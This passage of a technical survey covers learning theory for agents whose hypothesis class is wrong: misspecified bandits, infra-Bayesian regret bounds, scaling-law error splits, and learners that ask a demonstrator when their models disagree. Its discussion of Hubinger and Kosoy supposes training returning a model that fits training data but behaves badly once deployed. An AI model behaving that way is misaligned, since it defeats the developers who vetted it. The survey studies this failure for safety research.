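A Bayesian agent can go wrong even in an environment that doesn't change, because the bound is on log loss and the agent may need something else. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example with ordinary regression. Half of the examples lie at x = 0, y = 0. In the other half, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is pure noise around zero. The class contains polynomials up to degree 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x. That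 assumption is false, but the best prediction of y is 0 everywhere, and the simplest model in the class makes that prediction.

After 100 examples, the standard Bayesian forecast was a wavy curve with a large squared error. The main experiments used separate input variables instead of powers of x. In those, the forecast eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise really was constant, the extra variables did almost no harm.

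This happens because a mixture can behave like none of its members. Each polynomial has to predict the same spread everywhere. A mixture of many polynomials that nearly agree at x = 0 and scatter elsewhere can predict a narrow spread at zero and a wide one elsewhere, which fits these data. Its log loss is better than the best single member's, so its best-in-class regret can be negative while its squared error is poor. The class contains the correct curve, so its approximation error in squared loss is zero. All the excess squared error is therefore estimation error, so a bound on estimation error in one loss does not carry over to another.

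Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, gives each observation less influence by raising its likelihood to a power η below 1, and chooses η by how well the agent predicts successive observations. In the polynomial example, the chosen η was about 0.4. SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and nearly as well when it was right. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often the problem occurs in practice.

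### When the class is wrong by at most ε

Some theorists compare the agent with the truly best action instead of the best hypothesis, and assume in exchange that the class is nearly right. Their simplest setting is the bandit, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of k actions and receives a noisy reward that depends only on that action. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019), each action comes with d known features, and some linear function of the features predicts the average reward of every action to within ε. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret after n rounds is at most

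C · [√(d·n·log(nk)) + ε·n·√d·log n],

where C is a constant. The first term is a form of estimation error. It grows more slowly than n, so its share per round vanishes. The second is the price of approximation error. It grows in proportion to n (and slightly faster), so the agent may lose about ε√d per round, up to logarithms, however long it learns.

The factor √d is unavoidable in general. The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular unit vectors. Each action gets a different one of these vectors as its features, with overlaps of at most ε. One secret action has a reward of 1, and all the others have 0. The linear function whose weights equal the secret action's features predicts 1 for that action and a value between −ε and ε for every other, so the class contains a function that is wrong by at most ε. But trying any other action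 yields 0 and rules out only that action, so an agent has to try about half of the actions on average to find the reward. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, the construction needs about 11,000 features.

An agent that accepts a loss of order ε√d has a much easier task. Without noise, it can try at most 4d·log(log d) + 16 well-chosen actions, fit a linear function to the results, and find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With d = 50 features and ε = 0.01, it tries fewer than 300 actions, however many are available, and loses at most about 0.22.

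In ordinary regression under the same assumption, the expected squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the approximation error. Lattimore and colleagues attribute the difference to the inputs used to evaluate the learner. Regression error is averaged over inputs drawn from P, whereas an agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which may well be one whose reward the model overestimates. The agent thus creates its own distribution shift, with an effect like the misspecification amplification described earlier.

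The difficulty is greater in reinforcement learning when one choice leads to the next. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied tasks of H steps in which linear functions of d features predict the future reward of every policy to within some error. If the error is of order √(H/d) or more, the number of attempts an agent needs can grow exponentially with H. With two actions per step, a 20-step task has about a million possible sequences of actions. The result holds even if nothing is random and the agent knows exactly how actions lead from state to state. If the data came from one fixed distribution, the same assumptions would allow efficient learning. In Du and colleagues' interpretation, the agent does not know on which distribution its errors matter.

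Lattimore and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order ε√d/(1 − γ)² for agents with a simulator that can start from any state. Here γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. If γ is 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100.

These upper bounds all cover approximation and estimation error together, but only if ε is small for every action or state. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that realistic models often break down outside particular regions. A model that is excellent in most situations but fails in a few has a large ε, so the bound is useless even where the model is excellent.

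### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

An agent that learns well in a broad class may still fail to behave sensibly in an environment far from every member of that class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. Suppose that action A loses no points and action B loses one point, whatever the agent observes. The agent's class contains only bandits with observations 0 and 1. The agent plays B as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and plays A forever after the first deviation.

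In any bandit, chance soon breaks the alternating pattern, and the policy loses fewer than 2.2 points in expectation over an unlimited lifetime. If the observations do alternate, the policy plays B forever. The policy "always play A" also has low regret in the class, and it is right in both situations. The low-regret policies therefore correspond to the near-optimal set. The loss from having the wrong one is selection error, which no regret bound for the class limits.

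The essay concedes that no one would expect a real agent to have this particular flaw. But a broader hypothesis class would have the same problem with other sequences, since there are always regular sequences to which every hypothesis in the class assigns very low probability.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to give guarantees in such environments. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent could observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, which can specify one regularity and leave the rest open. One example is the set of all distributions under which every second bit is 0, which makes no prediction about the other bits. A Bayesian agent would have to average the set into a single distribution, and so make predictions about those bits too.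 In the interview, Kosoy called this a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity.

For pure prediction, the Bayesian approach sometimes works even when the environment is outside the hypothesis class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian mixture over all computable sequences. The theorem shows that Solomonoff induction learns that every second bit is 0 even if no computer could generate the other bits. The essay lists the case where the regular bits are noisy as open.

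Credal sets matter more for decisions. The infra-Bayesian agent rates each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and takes the action with the highest rating. Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask. The agent may decline the bet, or answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong.

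Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega can foresee his answers to two questions and ask one that he will get wrong. Bob wins only if he would have answered both correctly, which has a probability of ¼, so his expected gain is actually ¼ · $1.10 − ¾ · $1, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses the set of all distributions that agree on the 50% chances and differ in how Omega chooses. Every way of betting has an expected loss under some distribution in the set, whereas declining always gives zero, so Ingrid declines. Bob could also avoid the loss by dropping his assumption, but he would then have to believe in an odd causal link between his answer and the truth.

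Partial hypotheses also rule out some of the hidden flaws. The square-free sequence has a 1 at every position not divisible by a square above 1, and a 0 elsewhere. Environments with finitely many states almost never produce it for long, so an agent that learns all such environments could still play the worse action B whenever it sees this sequence. An infra-Bayesian class can include the law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, which this sequence obeys, without restricting the other bits.

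Suppose that the agent loses 2 points for each 1. If the agent always plays A, an adversary bound by this law can do the most damage by showing a 1 at every free position. Two-thirds of all positions are free, so the agent loses 1.33 points per turn. Against the flawed agent, the adversary can produce the square-free sequence. That sequence has slightly fewer 1s, about 61%, but the agent also loses a point per turn by playing B, for a total loss of 2.22 points per turn. The flawed policy therefore has high regret under the law, so an agent that learns the class cannot follow it, even though the law only partly describes the sequence.

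The protection depends on the class containing a law that explains most of the agent's good luck. If the class contains only credal versions of bandits, the policy that plays B on alternating bits still has low regret, because an adversary free enough to produce the alternation would do at least as much harm by showing a 1 every time.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

Appel and Kosoy turned these ideas into general regret bounds. In their setting, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action. In each round, the environment can pick any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the agent's action, and its choice may depend on everything that happened before. The comparator is the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the environment's choices. Regret after T rounds is T times this value minus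 the agent's expected total reward, for the worst environment that the hypothesis allows.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, since one may be more detailed than another. An agent with low regret on all of them gets an average reward close to or above the highest that any true hypothesis guarantees.

The algorithm learns through a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever it conflicts with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecast kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would keep winning and eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With N hypotheses and a failure probability of δ, the total squared error of the forecasts, on a suitable scale, is at most ln(2N/δ) however long the agent runs. For a thousand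 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is about 12. An additional, pessimistic bettor keeps the forecasts of reward from being too high.

For tasks that restart after H steps, with S states, A actions and T episodes, they obtain a regret of order

H · √(S³·A·T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^⅔. With a hundred times as many episodes, the average loss per episode now falls by a factor of 10 instead of about 4.6. The guarantee still takes long to become useful. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the expression is larger than T, and so guarantees nothing, until T passes 400,000.

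These bounds limit estimation error, which here is the reward lost by not knowing which partial hypothesis is true. They do not limit the gap between the guaranteed reward and what the agent could have earned in the actual environment, which takes the place of approximation error. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it forgoes an average of 0.3 per round forever, although its regret against the guaranteed value is zero.

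### Computing time and first experiments

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case. In this case, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome. The learner maintains an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers plausible. It rates each action by its worst outcome, after adding a bonus to each outcome's reward that grows as the outcome becomes less plausible, so that implausible outcomes rarely count as the worst. It plays the highest-rated action repeatedly until the implausibility of the average outcome, multiplied by the number of plays, reaches a fixed threshold. Then it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement increases the volume by at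 least a constant factor, so there are only about log T of them. The regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, and no learner can improve on √T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P equals NP. One such change is to let outcomes range over a simplex (the shape formed by all lists of probabilities) instead of a ball. Finding the best action is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. In another example, an agent that knows the hypothesis can easily find the best action, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

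Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems whose state doesn't change. In their main test, one arm pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to risky worlds, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse of the two kinds of world.

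| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky worlds | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior in risky worlds and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution raised median regret about a hundredfold. Every agent's hypotheses included the true world, even if only at low probability, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than a hypothesis class that omits the true world. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, whereas in the theorems it grows as √T.

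### Agents that keep learning and models that do not

The regret bounds assume that the agent keeps receiving feedback and learning from it, so a wrong choice among well-fitting hypotheses causes much less total error. In the earlier example of two features that agree in training and have opposite signs in deployment, gradient descent from zero returns the weights (½, ½), whose expected squared error on Q is 1. If the learner sees the correct answer after its first deployment prediction and refits, it moves to (1, 0), the only weights that fit both the old data and the new example. It then makes no further errors, so its total expected error over 1,000 predictions is 1, compared with 1,000 for a model that stays at (½, ½).

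The same reasoning works for larger classes. Suppose that an agent has a million candidate rules for a yes-or-no prediction, one of which is always right. If it follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistake so far, each of its own mistakes eliminates at least half of those rules, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. Similarly, in the mixture bound, selection error from a strong initial preference for the wrong hypotheses adds log(1/w) to the total loss only once, however many predictions the agent makes.

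If the hypothesis class does not contain the true environment, an agent may make infinitely many mistakes. In the sequence whose runs double in length, an agent that always guesses the outcome its forecast favours is wrong for roughly the first third of every run.

Limiting the number of mistakes does not prevent a large loss if one mistake is irreversible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the agent's first move is to choose a door. In one, the left door leads to the best possible reward forever and the right door to the worst. In the other, the doors are swapped. Any policy has at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door in at least one of the environments, so no policy has low regret in both. Theorists call this a trap. Traps cannot occur in bandit theory, where an action affects only the current reward,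 or in Appel and Kosoy's setting, where episodes restart. Other results rule them out by assuming that the agent can always return to any earlier state. Infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem, because an ordinary environment is a special case of a credal set.

The bounds also do not cover a frozen model, whose weights no longer change after training, if its inputs carry no record of earlier outcomes. Such a model repeats its mistake whenever the situation recurs, so its total selection error grows with use. Appel and Kosoy prove their bounds for an agent that learns directly from the real world. They contrast this with most earlier work on robust reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent in a simulation and then deploy it in the physical world. That approach needs an accurate enough simulation and a hypothesis class that contains it. *The World Is Bigger!* adds that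 an agent with limited capacity in a larger world does best by adapting continually instead of settling on a fixed solution. A frozen model cannot do this, which is one reason researchers dispute whether these theorems are relevant to deep learning.

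## Which error is largest for agents built from neural networks?

The practical importance of the theorems about misspecified agents depends partly on how much of a real network's error comes from the limits of its model class. For language models, researchers can estimate this share on the training distribution P. They have much less evidence for a deployment distribution Q, and most of the debate rests on theory.

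### A language model's loss in three parts

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average log loss of these predictions, in nats if the logarithms are natural. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

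loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" derives its formula for loss, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, from the classical split of risk. E is the Bayes risk, which for text is its entropy. Even a perfect predictor has this loss, because a sentence can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the approximation error of the best network with N parameters. B/D^β is the extra risk of a network trained on D tokens over that best one, so it combines estimation and optimization error.

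The formula combines estimation and optimization error because developers usually show a language model each text about once, so training stops well before it reaches the minimum of the empirical risk. The derivation goes straight from the best network in the class to the trained one, without a reference minimizer, whose choice makes the split between the two errors arbitrary for interpolating networks. Each batch is also close to a fresh sample from P, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the population risk.

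"About once" is an average across data sources. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which included 0.75 passes through their books, 1.24 through their main web collection and 3.4 through Wikipedia. Repetition can raise test loss. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) measures this excess loss and describes it with a curve that peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. In the same experiments, the loss of runs without repetition fit a constant floor plus a power law to within about 0.015 nats.

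For Chinchilla, the fitted values give a size part of 406.4/(7·10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08 nats, and a data part of 410.7/(1.4·10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16 nats. These numbers need correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. It found that the original optimizer had stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting loss over runs instead of summing it. Rounding the exponents made the published fit even worse.

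| Fit | Floor | Size part | Data part | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The correction halves the data part and raises the floor but hardly changes the size part. An error of 0.08 nats means the probability of the correct token is typically about 8% lower than it could be. Halving this error would take about seven times as many parameters.

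The size and data parts come out nearly equal because Hoffmann's team aimed for the lowest loss at a fixed amount of computing, which is roughly proportional to N times D. Making the network 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller lowers the size part by α percent and raises the data part by β percent. At the best balance these changes cancel, and since the corrected α and β are almost the same (0.35 and 0.37), the two parts must be almost equal too. Which error is largest on P therefore depends partly on how the developer budgets computing. Training the same network on ten times as much text would reduce the data part to about 0.03 nats and leave the size part as the larger.

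The size part is evidence of small but real misspecification, since no network of that size matches the true distribution of text. It also includes any optimization error that more data would not remove, so it isn't a pure measure of approximation error. It leaves out the error due to limited context, because Hoffmann's team defined the floor for predictors that see only a limited stretch of preceding text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that the entropy of the next token falls as the context gets longer, by the same amount for different architectures. A short context therefore adds loss that the formula includes in the floor, as if it were unavoidable.

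### How firm the numbers are

Nobody can observe the floor directly, and its estimated value depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models of computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula gave one near zero, which would make almost all of the loss avoidable. The paper favours the low floor because a long enough prefix occurs only once in the data, so its continuation has zero entropy in that sample. But the programmer might have continued in other ways, so this does not show that the true entropy is near zero.

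The separation into a size part and a data part is also an assumption. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which size and data interact. On one large set of runs, this formula fitted about as well as the Chinchilla formula (R² of 0.998 against 0.995), but its error in extrapolating to larger models was a third as large. If size and data interact, the size part has no single value.

Scaling-law fits are also underspecified. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data, and searched for other fits at least as good as the one from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated these to 300 times the largest training run, the most extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Some of this difference was optimization error, because the standard fits had a fitting loss 2%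 to 180% above the minimum. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75. For Chinchilla, the original and corrected fits predict similar total losses (1.94 and 1.97 nats) but divide them into parts quite differently, so the parts are less certain than the total.

### Error that separately trained models share

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the loss above the floor in another way, by averaging the predictions of separately trained models of the same size. The average prediction has a lower loss than the models do on average. The paper calls this difference the spread, and it measures how much the models disagree. The rest of the loss above the floor is error that the models share.

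The spread and the shared error both shrink as models grow, but the shared error shrinks faster. In one public family of models trained on web text, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the spread by about 31% and the shared error by about 42%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues relate the shared error mainly to limited capacity, which is approximation error. However, models trained in the same way on the same data can also share estimation error, or training can lead them all to the same bad solution. In the two-feature example, gradient descent from zero always returns (½, ½), so its error on Q would count as shared even though the class contains a perfect predictor.

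They also compared small ensembles with a single larger model on the same budget. The larger model usually won on ordinary web text. They then repeated the comparison on music notation, chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, some of which were unlike the models' training data. On these data, the spread between models could be several times higher, and the ensemble overtook the larger model in several families. This suggests that disagreement between models matters more relative to capacity on data unlike the training set.

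Apart from that comparison, these measurements are all averages over P. An average of 0.08 nats could come from a slight error on every token, or from one token in a hundred on which the model gives the right answer a probability about 3,000 times too low. If such tokens are common on Q, the loss there could be far higher. A scaling law also cannot distinguish between two networks that have the same loss on P but behave differently on Q.

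### A learner that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proposed a way to deal with several well-fitting models without choosing one. Their learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, in an environment that never restarts. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates a probability for each candidate model of the demonstrator, using the choices the demonstrator has made so far.
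2. It keeps every candidate whose probability is at least α times the total probability of the candidates ranked at or above it, where α is a small number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one candidate gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The learner goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.3. If the candidates gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

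In a toy test, the learner had about half a million candidate models of a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients. The learner asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

The guarantees depend on w, the prior probability of the true model. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the learner always keeps the true model among its candidates. As long as it does, its probability of choosing any given action itself is never higher than the demonstrator's. The learner also asks the demonstrator less and less often, but the bound on this is very loose. With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.1%, it only limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about five trillion.

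This approach deals with underspecification directly. In the two-feature example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) disagree on the first deployment input, so a learner that kept both would ask. But the approach works only if the candidates include an accurate enough model. The good straight-line fits to y = x² nearly agree at x = 3 and are all wrong there, so a learner that kept all of them would go ahead without asking. Cohen and colleagues assume that the class contains the true model, and they concede that this is often unrealistic. They suggest that the learner may still be safe if the best approximation in the class rarely does anything dangerous, but they do not prove it.

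A practical version would probably use several neural networks as the candidates, and they would have to differ enough to reveal the ambiguity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that networks disagree less when they share training. By their fitted formula, networks that share the first half of their training have about 63% less spread than independent networks. An ensemble that shares training to save compute could therefore agree when independent networks would disagree, and the agent would then fail to ask.

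### What it costs to keep every candidate

In the discussion of Cohen's post about the paper *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which caution requires many queries even though the class contains the truth. There are N decisions and N candidates, each with prior probability w = 1/N. On every decision, N − 1 candidates favor the same action and the remaining one predicts that it will be disastrous. The lone candidate is right on exactly one decision, which looks the same as the others. The learner has to query every time, so the number of queries grows as 1/w.

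Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when there are only two actions to choose between. Suppose that the true model has a prior probability of at least δ, and that the harmful models have a combined prior probability of at most ε. The learner adds up the prior probability of the surviving candidates that favor each action. It takes an action if that action's total is more than ε above the other's, since harmful models alone couldn't produce such a lead, or if no surviving candidate favors the other action. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.1% and δ equal to one in a million, this is about 1,010.

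Christiano accepted the calculation for this simple case but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A prior can include the truth and still give more weight to harmful models that fit the same data, in which case solving the problem by asking the demonstrator would take too many queries. Christiano also doubted that efficient algorithms would run many candidate models at once, since training a network looks more like a search for the single most probable one.

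### Hubinger and Kosoy on realizability

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, built a broader objection on that difference between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent returns one network, which Hubinger compared to the most probable model under a prior that favours simplicity. Suppose another model fits the training data as well as the true one, but behaves badly in deployment and is easier for training to find. Training will return the bad model even though the class also contains a true one, so the failure is selection error.

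Kosoy answered by proposing a different training method, in which developers would draw many synthetic environments from a broad prior and train a network to predict in all of them. The network would earn a small reward for accurate predictions, lose reward for overconfident ones, and get zero for asking the user. If the prior gives the real environment enough probability, deployment is another draw from the training distribution. A network that almost never made a wrong prediction in training would then be unlikely to make one in deployment, regardless of its internal workings. So anyone who expects it to fail in deployment must believe that the real environment is not a plausible draw from the prior, which Kosoy equates with denying realizability.

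Hubinger agreed that, on this definition, the difficulty lay in realizability, but questioned whether that assumption could hold in practice. Hubinger also doubted that purely synthetic data could teach a network enough to be useful in the real world, while Kosoy expected it to help networks learn from less data.

Hubinger and Kosoy were using "realizable" in two senses. For Hubinger, a problem is realizable if the class contains the true model, however unlikely training is to find it. Kosoy also requires the training distribution to give the real environment enough probability. The two-feature example is realizable only in Hubinger's sense. The class contains (1, 0), which is right everywhere, but the training data never include an input on which the two features differ.

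A short calculation shows how much probability is enough. Suppose that the prior gives the real environment a probability of w, and that the network fails with probability η on average over the prior. The real environment contributes w times its own failure probability to that average, and no environment contributes a negative amount. Therefore

probability of failure in the real environment ≤ η/w.

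If η is one in a million and w is 1%, the network fails in the real environment with probability at most one in 10,000. If w is one in a billion, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, so a positive prior probability is not enough on its own.

The bound resembles the one for the two-feature example, where a share p of the training data was informative. In that example, the error on Q was magnified estimation error if p was above zero and selection error if p was zero. Kosoy's assumption corresponds to a p above zero, and Hubinger's objection to a p of zero or one so small that training never draws anything like the real environment. Their positions do not contradict each other once the two senses are separated, but Kosoy and Hubinger still disagree about which situation developers can hope to create.

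### Whether any class can contain the world

Kosoy did not claim that real agents meet this assumption, and has argued elsewhere that non-realizability is unavoidable. Developers need a learning algorithm because they do not know most of what the agent will have to know, and could not write it all down if they did. They must therefore start from a very broad and mostly uninformative class of hypotheses. Kosoy does not believe that such a class could both be learnable and contain the exact truth. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe the world only in part, which is meant to remove the need for the class to contain the exact truth.

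David Matolcsi, who has also written about infra-Bayesianism, agrees that these hypotheses need less detail than Bayesian ones, but suspects that an agent would still need unfeasibly detailed ones to perform well. For example, a self-driving car's only hypothesis might be that traffic lights change in a fixed order. That hypothesis is true, but it doesn't rule out every other car swerving into this one, so the worst case is about equally bad whatever the car does. To drive sensibly, the car would need hypotheses that rule out most of what other drivers could do but never would. Matolcsi also considers the worst-case rule unnecessarily paranoid, and guesses that only the basic Bayesian idea of updating on evidence will help people understand how an advanced AI thinks.

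Exact realizability fails for language models too, as shown by the part of their loss that depends on model size. But a slightly wrong model class may do little harm unless something in deployment magnifies the error.

### Where a small error in the class can grow

An agent's own actions can magnify an error. If an imitator makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that the demonstrator never faced, where it is more likely to make another. Cohen and colleagues cite Ross and Bagnell's result that an error rate of ε in the demonstrator's situations can lead to about T²ε errors over T steps. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

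Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, describe cases in which the class is responsible for the original error. A self-driving car may be unable to recognize the hand gestures that a human driver relies on at a junction. A humanoid robot cannot copy a person's movements exactly because its body is different. More parameters would not help in either case. They prove that, for one idealized method, the imitator's shortfall in total reward is at most

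3/(1 − γ) · (distance from the expert's behaviour to the closest behaviour in the class) + a sampling term,

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. More demonstrations shrink only the sampling term. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the distance by 300.

Practice can reduce the harm by showing the learner which of its unavoidable mistakes have serious consequences. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend practising from situations that the learner can reach by itself. Learning to finish a backflip from the halfway point doesn't help a robot that can't get to that point. But errors can also compound without misspecification. If training chose a bad network from an adequate class, that network would drift into unfamiliar situations in the same way.

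Other agents are harder for the model class to represent. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models, which avoids the usual problem of an agent being too small to model its environment. Two networks that model each other cannot both be bigger. This limit need not cause a large loss, because a network may only need to respond well to its opponent, not predict it exactly. An opponent that looks for the network's weak points can make the loss much larger, but those weak points may come from selection error as well as misspecification.

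On long tasks, no network in the class can use information from before the start of its context, however many parameters it has, unless the agent keeps notes. But many failures on long tasks do not look like limits of the class. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same science questions and programming tasks at least 30 times each. They split the errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. The share due to variance grew with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

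If a network solves a task on some attempts and fails on others, networks in its class can evidently solve it. Such failures also do not show selection error between trained networks, because the randomness comes from sampling the outputs of one fixed network. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that second trend was noisy.

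### The case for and against practical relevance

The misspecification researchers can measure is small and shrinks as networks grow, which is the best argument against giving the agent theorems much weight. Selection error can be large even when the class is adequate. The speech models that differed only in their seeds were almost equally accurate on P, but their accuracy on volunteers' recordings varied widely. Selection error therefore looks more serious than misspecification for a frozen network that makes separate predictions, at least in the cases researchers have tested. The regret bounds do not limit selection error in such a network, because they apply to agents that keep learning.

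The argument in favour is that adding parameters does not reduce some limits of the class, such as missing sensors, a limited context and other learners of similar size. An agent that keeps several models and asks for help when they disagree also needs protection in case all the models are wrong together, and a theory that assumes realizability cannot provide it. Infra-Bayesianism at least addresses that case, even if Matolcsi is right that its hypotheses would need too much detail.

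The evidence does not show which error is larger for agents that act over long periods, because it comes from settings where the model's actions do not change what it sees next. The scaling laws describe how well models predict text that people wrote, and the seed experiments compare models on fixed test sets.
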